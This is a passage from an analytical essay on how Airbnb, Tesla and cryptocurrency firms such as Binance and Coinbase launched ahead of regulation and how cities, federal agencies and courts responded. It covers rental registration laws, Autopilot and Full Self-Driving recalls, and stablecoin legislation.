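The victory protected Airbnb for less than a year. In June 2016 San Francisco's legislators voted to penalize websites that listed unregistered homes. Airbnb sued, and in August the city rewrote the ordinance to apply to bookings rather than listings, making it a misdemeanour for a company to collect a fee for booking an unregistered home.

Airbnb's main defence was section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Someone libelled in a web forum generally can't sue the forum, for example, although they could sue a newspaper that printed the same libel on its letters page. Hosts wrote Airbnb's listings, so the company argued that the city couldn't punish it for them. It said that the only practical way to avoid illegal bookings was to check every listing and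 remove the unregistered ones, and that this was a publisher's job.

In November 2016 Judge James Donato refused to block the ordinance. He reasoned that Airbnb could still publish any listing it liked, and that the penalty applied only when the company took a fee for a booking, which was its own conduct. In March 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reached the same conclusion about a similar ordinance in Santa Monica. The court accepted that a company might well remove listings that nobody could legally book, but found that the ordinance didn't require it to.

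Airbnb was vulnerable because it handled the transaction. A site that only published advertisements and left guests to pay hosts directly would have had a much better defence, but it would have attracted guests less. They trusted Airbnb partly because it held their money until they arrived. Similarly, Uber's control over rides counted against it in the Elite Taxi case.

Airbnb settled with San Francisco in May 2017. New hosts had to register before they could list a home, existing hosts had until January 2018 to register, and Airbnb would remove any host the city rejected. When the deadline passed, Airbnb's listings in the city had fallen from more than 8,000 to roughly 4,000. Some of the missing listings had probably been idle, so bookings may have fallen less.

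The new ordinance gave registered hosts no reason to protest, because they could still rent for 90 nights. A host who wanted to fight it would have had to argue publicly for the right not to register.

Chicago provides more careful evidence that the platform's cooperation matters. The city allowed short-term rentals but limited and taxed them and required registration. Jin, Wagman and Zhong (2024), in *The Effects of Short-Term Rental Regulation*, compared Chicago with three other cities and found that active Airbnb listings fell by 16.4% in two years. The effect was statistically significant only after the platforms began sending the city detailed data.

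### New York's Local Law 18

New York took much longer to reach the same solution. In October 2016 the state made it illegal to advertise an apartment for a stay that would break the 2010 law, with fines of up to $7,500. Airbnb sued the same day, then dropped the case in December after the city agreed to fine only hosts, not the company. In 2018 the city passed a law requiring platforms to hand over their hosts' details every month. A federal judge blocked it in January 2019, finding that it probably violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. In a 2020 settlement, Airbnb agreed to share a narrower set of data.

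New York's Local Law 18, adopted in January 2022, requires hosts to register and Airbnb to check their registrations, so enforcement doesn't depend on inspectors finding illegal rentals. A host applies to the Office of Special Enforcement and must show that the home is their permanent residence. The office refuses rent-regulated apartments, public housing, and buildings whose owners have asked it to prohibit short-term rentals. Approved hosts receive a registration number. Airbnb must check the registration with the city before processing a booking, and it may not complete the booking if the registration isn't valid. The city can fine the company for bookings it processes without this check.

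Airbnb called the law a de facto ban and sued again. A state judge dismissed the case in August 2023, and enforcement began on 5 September, The Real Deal reported. Klossner rejects the word "ban" because the law only stopped rentals that were already illegal. He is right about the law, but most hosts had been able to ignore the state's prohibition for 13 years, so enforcement affected them much as a new ban would have.

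One website had more than 38,000 active listings in New York at the start of 2023, according to Karp. By September 2026 the whole city had just over 3,500 registered hosts, according to the New York City Office of Special Enforcement's *New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered to Host*. Airbnb's own listings fell by about 92%, according to its *New report finds NYC’s short-term rental law takes toll on outer boroughs*. Many hosts switched to stays of 30 days or more, which the law doesn't cover, so not all of those homes left Airbnb.

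### Did rents fall?

Nobody has found a clear effect of the law on New York's rents, though the city said it would protect housing. Rents across the metropolitan area rose 3.4% in the year before enforcement began and 3.5% in the year after, according to figures from the property website Zillow reported by Business Insider. The number of homes available to rent in the city grew by 15.4% in the first of those years and 3.4% in the second. The datastream blog post *What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish?* compared neighbourhoods and also found no meaningful reduction in rent growth.

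The number of illegal rentals helps explain this. Klossner's figures imply that New York has about 2.3 million rental homes, so 18,000 illegal rentals would be less than 1% of them. But only roughly 32,000 of the city's rental homes (1.41%) were vacant in 2023. Returning even half of the 18,000 to the market would noticeably help people looking for an apartment while barely changing the average rent.

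Research elsewhere points to small effects on housing costs. Koster, van Ommeren and Volkhausen, in *Short-Term Rentals and the Housing Market*, compared homes on either side of the borders of 18 cities in Los Angeles County that severely restricted short-term rentals. They found that the restrictions cut listings by 50% and house prices by 2%. In a separate comparison over time, they found that rents also fell by 2%. Chaves Fonseca, in *Short-Term Rentals and Residential Rents*, compared Santa Monica with a weighted combination of other places that had followed a similar path before its ordinance. Entire-home listings fell by 60%, but he found no evidence that rents changed.

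An effect of 2% would be hard to see in New York, where rents were already rising by more than that every year. Rents might also have risen faster without the law, so Manhattan's median rent passing $4,000 doesn't prove Airbnb's claim that the law failed. By Airbnb's own figure, rents rose 4.1% in more than 20 months, which is not especially fast.

Hotels in New York have become more expensive. The average room cost about $336 a night in the year to March 2026, and 84.1% of rooms were occupied, according to city figures in EconoTimes' *NYC Keeps Short-Term-Rental Rules as Chesky Seeks Primary-Home Rentals* (2026). Removing tens of thousands of cheaper short-term rentals probably contributed. But tourism was also recovering from the pandemic, and the city had been using many hotels to house migrants, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from Local Law 18.

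### Airbnb's campaign to return

Airbnb has been asking New York to relax the law since at least September 2024, when it published an appeal arguing that the rules had hurt travellers and hosts without helping renters (Fortune, 2024). In early 2025 it put $5 million into a political committee, Affordable New York, and it planned to double that sum, according to City & State's *Airbnb to up its spending in NY races to $10 million* (2025).

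The committee spent more than $163,000 trying to elect a new Bronx borough president. That candidate lost by 37 points, according to Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025). Other money went to council members who faced little or no opposition. One billboard thanked Farah Louis, who had no primary. Louis was sponsoring one of two bills to loosen the rules, and Mercedes Narcisse the other. The Hotel and Gaming Trades Council, the hotel workers' union, opposed both bills and says in *Airbnb-backed bills fail in City Council* that Airbnb gave Narcisse more than $250,000 in support.

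Narcisse's bill would have let people in one- and two-family houses take four guests instead of two and rent out their homes while away. At a hearing in November 2025, she and Louis argued that Black homeowners were at risk of foreclosure and needed the income, a more sympathetic case than Airbnb could make for itself. Klossner replied that the bills would affect every home in the city by changing the legal definition of a family, and that 320,000 rental homes in small houses could become tourist accommodation. That number was an upper limit, since few landlords would give up a steady tenant for occasional tourists. Bloomberg Law's *Airbnb’s NYC Comeback Dashed After Bill Easing Restrictions Dies* (2025) reported that the council ended the year without voting on the bill.

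Joe Gebbia, one of Airbnb's founders, had meanwhile given $3.5 million to groups backing Andrew Cuomo for mayor, according to Citizens Union's *Super PACs in the 2025 New York City General Election* (2025). Zohran Mamdani won the election. In March 2026, Mamdani and the council's leaders refused to suspend the rules for the football World Cup, as Lans (2026) reported in *New York City rejects bid to lift Airbnb restrictions*. Narcisse introduced a new version of her bill in April, and it is still in committee. On 30 November, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, asked to meet Mamdani and proposed letting people rent out their main home if their lease allows it. City Hall said it was not seeking any change.

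Airbnb won in San Francisco when thousands of hosts were still earning money from rentals and feared losing it. By the time it started spending heavily on New York elections, enforcement had already ended that income for most of its hosts there, so they had less reason to organize. Its guests mostly lived elsewhere and couldn't vote in the city, while the hotel workers' union had members there whose jobs were at stake. Airbnb also couldn't easily ask the state to overrule the city, as Uber had done in Texas, because the state's own 2010 law banned most of the same rentals.

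### European registration and Barcelona's licences

Airbnb's 2019 victory in the EU's highest court made it harder for countries to restrict the company. But in 2020 the court held that cities with housing shortages could require hosts to get permits. Like New York before them, European cities could regulate hosts but often couldn't find them.

Since 20 May 2026, an EU regulation has applied to platforms in countries that choose to register short-term rentals. Platforms must display each home's registration number, make random checks, and send the authorities data on addresses and nights booked, which large platforms must do every month. The regulation sets no limit on rentals, and it is weaker than Local Law 18 because platforms don't have to verify the registration before every booking.

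Barcelona plans to go further and end tourist flats altogether. In June 2024 its mayor, Jaume Collboni, announced that the city would not renew the licences of about 10,000 flats when they expire in November 2028. The plan relies on a Catalan law that put a time limit on licences, and Spain's Constitutional Court upheld that law in March 2025. Letting licences expire won't remove unlicensed flats, so the city will still need the platforms' data to find them.

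## Tesla's driver-assistance software on public roads

Many of Airbnb's hosts broke laws that officials struggled to enforce. Tesla had an easier start because no American law required anyone to approve the software that steers its cars. In October 2015 the company switched on Autopilot in cars that customers already owned. The software keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead.

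### Why Tesla needed no permission

European carmakers need a government's approval before they can sell a new model. American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards, as James Owens, who then ran the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains in *NHTSA and the Future of Automotive Technology*. The standards cover only some parts of a car, and none covered software like Autopilot. NHTSA can require a recall of anything that poses an unreasonable risk, but only after it finds the problem.

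Owens thought NHTSA should not write a standard for a technology until it was mature enough to test. He cited early air bags as a warning, because the agency required them before it understood them well and they killed or seriously injured people who sat too close. But Tesla changes its software many times a year, so a regulator that waits for a finished design may wait indefinitely.

State rules for self-driving cars mostly depend on levels of automation defined by SAE International, an engineering body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions and the driver takes over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a defined area. A Level 5 car, which nobody sells, would drive itself anywhere.

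California requires permits only for driving systems at Level 3 or above. Tesla began selling an option named "Full Self-Driving" in 2016, but its lawyers told California officials in 2020 that the software was Level 2. The level depends on what the driver has to do, so Tesla could keep adding abilities without a permit as long as it held the driver responsible.

Tesla mainly needed legislators to do nothing about Autopilot. But its promise of cars that would eventually drive themselves depended on legal permission in states like California, which makes that part of the business regulatory entrepreneurship.

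### Millions of cars by software update

Tesla had fitted cars with the necessary cameras and sensors for a year before it released Autopilot, so owners only had to download an update. In October 2020 it gave a small group of customers a test version of Full Self-Driving, which also handles city streets. Two months later, NHTSA wrote in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) that special standards for self-driving systems might be premature. Tesla opened the test to everyone in North America who had bought Full Self-Driving in November 2022, and about 400,000 people had it by the end of the year.

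These cars were already on the road, and some owners had paid as much as $15,000 for the option and would have objected to losing it. But Tesla could have used the same updates to switch the software off within days if a regulator had required it, so enforcing a ban would have been technically much easier than removing Uber's drivers from the streets.

### Investigations and recalls

A driver died in Florida in May 2016 when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a lorry. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. In June 2021 it ordered manufacturers to report serious crashes involving systems at automation Level 2 or above, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles* (2021). The order gave the agency a regular source of evidence but didn't restrict the software.

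That August NHTSA opened a new investigation of Autopilot, starting with 11 crashes. It had reviewed nearly 1,000 by late 2023, according to Digital Dealer, a trade publication. Government Fleet, citing the Associated Press, reported that the agency had sent investigators to 35 crashes since 2016, with at least 17 deaths. NHTSA suspected that an automated system was running in those 35 crashes, but that does not show that the system caused them.

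Tesla recalled 362,758 cars in February 2023 because Full Self-Driving could break traffic laws at junctions. In December it recalled all 2,031,220 cars with any version of Autopilot, including those from the February recall, because the system did too little to keep drivers attentive. In its filing with NHTSA for that second recall, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*, Tesla said it did not agree with the agency's analysis but was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation.

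In a recall, a manufacturer must legally tell owners about a defect and fix it for free. Tesla's fix was another update, with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on driver attention. The cars stayed on the road and kept Autopilot. By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of them, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

That figure only shows that the cars received the update. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* records that when the agency closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another to find out whether the fix worked. Drivers can still misuse the newer software. After 43 drivers were filmed asleep, a congressman asked NHTSA in September 2026 whether Tesla's driver monitoring worked, Popa (2026) reported in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*. The videos can't show how common such misuse is.

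NHTSA has also investigated Full Self-Driving. In October 2024 it began examining about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened an investigation of 2.88 million cars over traffic violations such as running red lights. The agency had 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Both sets of figures come from a Xinhua report reposted by Sina, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

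In May 2026 NHTSA rejected a request to drop Level 2 systems from its crash-reporting order, noting that the reports had informed many investigations. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). That regulation would still cover only crash reporting and would not set a standard for how well the software must drive.

### The product names and the Benavides verdict

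California's motor-vehicle department instead used its power to license manufacturers and dealers. In July 2022 it accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". An administrative judge agreed and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The department adopted the findings in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to change its marketing. Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend the licences.

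A jury imposed a larger cost. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver was looking for his dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about 3% of Tesla's 2024 profit. Many similar verdicts would be harder to treat as a cost of doing business.

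| Release | Measure | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, October 2015 | Federal crash-reporting order, June 2021 | 5 years 8 months |
| Autopilot, October 2015 | Recall of 2 million cars, December 2023 | 8 years 2 months |
| Autopilot, October 2015 | Benavides verdict, August 2025 | 9 years 10 months |
| Autopilot, October 2015 | California's decision on the names, December 2025 | 10 years 2 months |
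| Full Self-Driving test, October 2020 | Recall of 362,758 cars, February 2023 | 2 years 4 months |

If the December 2023 recall counts as the first real limit on Autopilot, the response lag was therefore about eight years, compared with about two weeks for Uber in Portland. NHTSA started investigating Autopilot within a year, so the delay came more from what the agency could prove than from a failure to notice the product.

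### What crash figures can show

Tesla says its software makes driving safer. For the third quarter of 2025 it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, compared with a national average of about one for every 702,000 miles. But people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Tesla's cars are also newer than average, and the company counts only crashes serious enough to set off an air bag or similar device, while the national figure includes less serious ones.

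The type of road can distort safety comparisons, as an invented example shows. Suppose people do half their driving on motorways, where they crash once every 2 million miles, and half in cities, where they crash once every 500,000 miles. Overall, they crash once every 800,000 miles. Software that drives only on motorways, and is exactly as safe there as a person, would crash once every 2 million miles and so appear two and a half times as safe.

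NHTSA also made a mistake with such figures. Its 2017 report on the Florida crash said that crash rates had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla's cars received automatic steering. Quality Control Systems, a research firm, sued to get the data and found that mileage records were missing or incomplete for most of the cars. Among those with complete records, the crash rate had gone up.

The federal crash reports can't settle the matter either. Companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Tesla's cars send data to the company automatically, so it may learn of crashes that another manufacturer would miss, which makes its raw total look worse by comparison. Companies can also ask the agency to withhold the software version and the description of the crash.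 *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes such redactions in the record of a fatal crash.

A report that the system was "engaged" during a crash doesn't establish that the system caused it. In July 2026 federal investigators found that a Tesla driver who hit a house in Texas and killed a woman had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The Benavides jury, however, held Tesla partly responsible for a crash in which the driver had also overridden the software.

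The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) cites mixed independent research on Level 2 systems. Some studies found fewer crashes, others found little evidence of a benefit, and several found that drivers stopped paying attention. The findings on inattention matter most for Tesla because its legal position depends on the driver watching the road.

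### Robotaxis with and without permits

Uber tried the Level 2 argument for cars it was developing to drive themselves. On 14 December 2016 it began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without California's testing permit, which cost $150. Uber said it didn't need one because an employee sat behind the wheel and monitored the car, much as a Tesla driver does with Autopilot. A week later, the state revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no permit, and in March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian there.

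California could stop Uber's cars quickly because there were only 16 and one company ran them all. Tesla's software was already in tens of thousands of privately owned cars, and cancelling their registrations would have punished the owners.

Waymo, Google's sister company, applied for permits in California. It received permission to test without a driver in 2018 and to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco in August 2023. The state could also stop a company quickly by suspending its permits, as it did to Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023, about three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Waymo has kept its lead despite waiting for permits. Its cars have driven over 200 million miles autonomously, while Tesla says its robotaxis have driven 10 million, as Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Tesla did not specify how many of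 its miles were supervised.

Even 10 million driverless miles would be weak evidence about how often robotaxis kill people. Owens gives the American rate for 2019 as 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, or 0.11 per 10 million. Robotaxis five times as dangerous as the average car would still have a better than even chance of driving that far without killing anyone.

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025. Texas had barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles in 2017, the year it overruled Austin on Uber. Two days before the launch, the governor signed a law requiring companies to get state authorization for driverless services, but the law had not yet taken effect. Tesla started with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025).

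By November 2026 the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, Kothari reported in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. It also ran in the San Francisco Bay Area, but with drivers supervising the cars because of California's rules. Tesla has therefore expanded fastest where the law is least restrictive, as Barry and Pollman would expect.

On 3 September 2026 Tesla put its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. Many federal standards assume that a car has these controls. A manufacturer can ask for an exemption, but for at most 2,500 vehicles a year, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has talked of two million Cybercabs. Tesla instead certified that the car met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit of that claim on the day the service began, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The agency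 will examine how far Tesla's certification relied on the company's own decision that some standards don't apply to a car without manual controls.

The audit was much faster than anything NHTSA did about Autopilot, but it didn't stop the service. In October Tesla said more than 300 Cybercabs were operating in Austin, according to EcoPortal's *Tesla supera los 300 Cybercabs en Austin* (2026).

### Europe and China

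Full Self-Driving reached European customers more than five years after the first Americans, because in Europe Tesla needed approval before it could release the software. Tesla focused on getting approval from the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW. In November 2025 it encouraged supporters to contact the RDW, which asked them to stop and said their messages would not affect its decision. Tesla also privately pressed the RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill, according to e-mails that Reuters obtained (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*).

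The RDW approved the software in spring 2026. By October seven other countries had also granted national approvals, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. Prior (2026), in the Foreign Policy Journal, counted 12 states in favour in late November. The vote may take place on 15 December, according to a *Q&A* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group.

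Tesla has made concessions while it waits. It renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" and will let the software exceed speed limits by at most 10%, down from 50%, as Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. In California, the dispute over the product's names lasted more than three years.

Tesla released driver-assistance features for city streets in China in February 2025. Within two months, Chinese regulators had tightened their control over software updates and told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance as autonomous driving. That September they proposed a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, which they planned to apply from 2027.

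### The dealer laws

Tesla's campaign against state laws that require independent dealers has been slower. Where it hasn't won an exception, it has sometimes found a way around the law. Under a 2020 settlement with Michigan, it can deliver and service cars there as long as the sale legally takes place in another state. It has also opened showrooms on tribal land in New Mexico and Connecticut, where state dealer laws don't apply. Tesla has its headquarters and a large factory in Texas, but the state still bans direct sales, so Texans order their cars online. Autopilot had no opponent like the dealers, who lose business when Tesla sells directly.

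## Cryptocurrency firms and financial law

Cryptocurrency firms faced greater legal risks than Tesla, which could lose to the car dealers in Texas and still sell cars in other states, without its executives risking prison. The main American financial laws are federal, and breaking some of them is a crime. On Barry and Pollman's account, both facts should discourage a firm from launching first and changing the law later. Binance still launched first, and within about six months it was the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the world.

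A cryptocurrency token, such as a bitcoin, is a digital unit that people own and transfer without a bank, through a record shared among many computers. Customers buy and sell tokens on an exchange, and most leave their tokens and cash with the company that runs it.

### Securities and money transmission

The first disputed question is whether a token is a security, like a share or a bond. A company that sells securities to the public has to register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish details of its finances. An exchange that trades them has to register too.

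The test comes from a 1946 Supreme Court case about a Florida company that sold strips of orange grove along with contracts to tend the trees. The court held that a deal is an investment contract, and therefore a security, if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Bitcoin probably isn't a security under this test because no company runs it. A token that a startup sells to fund its software is much more similar to the orange grove deal, since buyers may expect to profit from the startup's work.

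Resales are harder, because someone who buys that token from a stranger on an exchange has no contract with the startup. In July 2023 two federal judges in Manhattan disagreed about this. One held that Ripple had sold securities when it dealt directly with institutions, but not when it sold the same token anonymously on exchanges. The other rejected that distinction in a case against a different company.

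The second question is who needs a money-transmission licence. A business that takes money from one person and sends it to another needs a licence in almost every state. It must also register with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, check its customers' identities and report suspicious payments. FinCEN said in 2013 that these federal rules cover companies that exchange virtual currency for customers, so an ordinary exchange could hardly argue that it was exempt. The harder cases involve developers whose software moves tokens they never hold. In August 2025 a jury convicted a developer of Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where tokens came from, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. He had argued that users always controlled their own funds.

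Running an unlicensed money-transmitting business is a federal felony punishable by up to five years in prison, while the SEC can only bring civil cases. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, seems to have acted on this difference. It collected state licences and registered with FinCEN, but listed tokens that the SEC later called securities. This fits Barry and Pollman's observation that the criminal penalty made mobile-payment companies more careful.

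### Binance

Changpeng Zhao launched Binance from Shanghai in July 2017. China ordered exchanges to close that September, and the company moved to Japan, whose regulator warned it in March 2018 for operating without registration. Binance then announced a move to Malta, but in 2020 Malta's regulator said it had never licensed the company. Zhao declined to name a headquarters and said the office was wherever he was. Each regulator therefore had to establish jurisdiction over Binance before it could act.

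In 2019 Binance said it would block Americans from its main exchange and opened a smaller one for them. But it kept many of its biggest American traders on the main exchange and helped some of them hide their location. According to prosecutors, Zhao told employees that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". The SEC's complaint quotes a 2018 message in which the chief compliance officer told a colleague that they were running an unlicensed securities exchange in the United States. Binance behaved as if it doubted its legal position, as Uber did when it hid its cars from inspectors.

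On 21 November 2023, Binance pleaded guilty to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act, failing to register as a money transmitter and violating sanctions. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Changpeng Zhao* describes a "deliberate and calculated effort to profit" by putting growth and market share ahead of American law. The sanctions charge covered at least 1.1 million transactions between customers in the United States and Iran, worth more than $898 million, according to InvestmentNews' *Binance to pay $4.3B in settlement as firm, CEO plead guilty*. Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion, leave the American market completely and accept outside monitors.

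Zhao pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering and resigned as chief executive. His $50 million fine counted towards the $150 million he owed another regulator, according to Ledger Insights' *Binance DOJ settlement $4.3 billion. CZ steps down, pleads guilty*. The charge carried up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors asked for three years, and in April 2024 the judge sentenced him to four months.

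The SEC had also sued Binance and Zhao in June 2023, but it dropped the case in May 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office and appointed a new chairman. Trump pardoned Zhao on 23 October 2025, and the White House said the previous administration had prosecuted him as part of a war on cryptocurrency. Critics pointed out that earlier that year an Abu Dhabi investment fund had bought a $2 billion stake in Binance using a token issued by the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The pardon cleared Zhao's conviction but did not refund Binance's penalty.

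### Whether the penalty exceeded the gain

According to its plea agreement, Binance's unlicensed American business brought in about $1.6 billion between August 2017 and October 2022. The penalty was about $4.3 billion, or 2.7 times as much. A firm that knew both figures in advance, and counted those proceeds as its only gain, would still have expected to profit from breaking the law if it thought its chance of being caught was below 37% (1.6 divided by 4.3). Binance also had the use of the money for years before it paid the penalty.

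But American customers were worth more to Binance than the fees they paid. An exchange improves as more people trade on it, because buyers and sellers can find each other quickly at a good price. Large American traders therefore helped attract customers in other countries. Attorney General Merrick Garland said Binance had become the largest exchange "in part because of the crimes it committed". According to the SEC's complaint, Binance's worldwide revenue was at least $11.6 billion from June 2018 to July 2021. The penalty was about 37% of that figure, but nobody can say how much Binance would have earned if it had turned Americans away from the beginning.

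The settlement also allowed Binance to continue operating, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Pleads Guilty, Pays $4.3 Billion to End Legal Woes* (2023), and Zhao kept his shares, which were worth billions. So the penalty was probably larger than the profit from American customers but smaller than the value of the business those customers helped to build. Criminal law eventually forced Binance out of the United States and Zhao out of his job, which civil fines had not done to Uber. But this took more than six years from Binance's launch, and Zhao's four-month sentence and pardon may not do much to deter other founders.

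### Coinbase and the SEC

Coinbase has operated from the United States since 2012 and couldn't avoid American regulators by moving from country to country. It sold shares to the public in April 2021 after the SEC reviewed its prospectus, and it later argued that the SEC had known what its business was. The SEC replied that reviewing a prospectus does not mean approving the business. In 2022 Coinbase formally asked for rules written for tokens. The SEC had not answered when it sued the company on 6 June 2023 for running an unregistered exchange. It refused the request that December.

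In March 2024 a federal judge let most of the SEC's claims against Coinbase go ahead, finding that existing law could cover many of the tokens on its exchange. Coinbase was losing when the SEC dropped the case on 27 February 2025, about five weeks after Trump took office, and it never had to close the exchange.

This victory was less secure than a new law, because a later president could appoint a stricter SEC chairman. The industry therefore wanted legislation and had already started spending heavily on the people who would write it.

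### Fairshake and Stand With Crypto

Fairshake is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Coinbase, Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz are its main backers. Cryptocurrency committees spent $130 million on the 2024 elections, including about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry. Brown lost, and Fairshake took credit. It also claimed to have backed the winner in 91% of its races that year.

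Fairshake claimed a similar success rate in November 2026, with 86 wins in 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted safe and close races separately. White is a critic of the industry, but her method is reasonable because a small donation to a certain winner raises a committee's success rate without affecting the result. By her count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to losing candidates. Brown returned to the Senate although the industry spent $64 million to stop him.

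Those losses don't prove that the money had no effect, because most of it went to Republicans and 2026 was a bad year for them everywhere. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that Republicans received $125.5 million of the industry's support and Democrats received $45 million. By the same reasoning, Fairshake's success in 2024 owed something to a good Republican year. White thinks much of the committees' influence in Congress came from politicians' fear of them, and politicians will probably be less afraid now.

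Coinbase also tried to organize its customers. In 2023 it launched Stand With Crypto, a campaign group that grades politicians on their support for the industry and claims more than two million members in the United States. Joining is free and requires only an online form, so the membership count is weak evidence of how many members would change their vote. The Federal Reserve's annual household survey found that about 8% of adults had used or held cryptocurrency in 2024, mostly as an investment. These users have less at stake than an Uber driver or an Airbnb host whose monthly income depends on the service.

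The committees' advertisements rarely mention cryptocurrency, which suggests that the committees didn't expect it to win votes. Lang and Price (2026) report in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* that some Democratic primary candidates successfully attacked rivals for their ties to the industry. Cryptocurrency's political strength came mainly from money, whereas Uber's riders may have helped to get ride-hailing legalized.

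### The GENIUS Act

The money did help the industry get one national law, the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on 18 July 2025. Lang and Price credit its passage to lawmakers the money helped elect in 2024. The act covers payment stablecoins, which are tokens for making payments. The issuer must redeem each token for a fixed amount of money, usually a dollar, and promises that it will keep a stable value. Under the act, a stablecoin from an approved issuer is not a security, which settles the first disputed question for these tokens.

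Congress has legalized issuing payment stablecoins with permission. A subsidiary of an insured bank can get approval from its regulator, and other companies can get it from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks. A state can also license issuers with up to $10 billion of stablecoins outstanding if its rules are substantially similar to the federal ones. Binance had entered its own business without permission, but anyone who knowingly issues payment stablecoins that way faces up to five years in prison.

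An issuer must hold at least one dollar of reserves for every dollar of stablecoins. The reserves can be cash, bank deposits, Treasury bills maturing within 93 days, or a few similarly safe assets. The issuer must publish its holdings every month, and an accounting firm must examine the report. Issuers can't pay interest to holders, a restriction that banks wanted because they feared losing deposits. TerraUSD, a token meant to stay at a dollar, shows why reserves matter. It relied mainly on a trading mechanism involving a second token, and about $40 billion of value disappeared when both collapsed in May 2022.

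The GENIUS Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, or 120 days after the regulators issue their final rules if that is earlier, according to the law firm Chapman (2026). The regulators missed their deadline of 18 July 2026. The OCC issued its main rule on 21 October, covering reserves, redemption, capital and supervision (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026). The 120 days from then would end on 18 February 2027, so the January date applies. The OCC left money laundering and sanctions for a separate rule with the Treasury.

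The Federal Reserve did not propose its stablecoin rules until late September (Campbell 2026, *Fed proposes stablecoin rules under GENIUS Act*). State regulators, through their national association, CSBS, had criticized the OCC's proposal as too weak on capital and consumer protection (*A Look Back at One Year of GENIUS Implementation*). State regulators have an interest here because companies can choose between a state and a federal licence.

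### The Clarity Act

The industry wanted a second law, the Clarity Act, much more. It would have divided the regulation of tokens between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), with most of the market going to the CFTC, a far smaller agency. Critics told NPR that this was a way to avoid close scrutiny (*A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate*, 2026). The industry denied it, and a Coinbase executive said that tens of millions of Americans were investing without clear regulatory oversight.

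The House passed a version of the CLARITY Act in July 2025. On 15 September 2026, the Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). Democrats won control of Congress in November. The bill expires when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and its passage before then is possible but unlikely, according to an industry study described in *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process* (Bulusu, 2026). Patrick Witt, a former White House adviser on cryptocurrency, puts the chance of reviving even parts of it below 50%, according to Basis Desk's *Patrick Witt* (2026).

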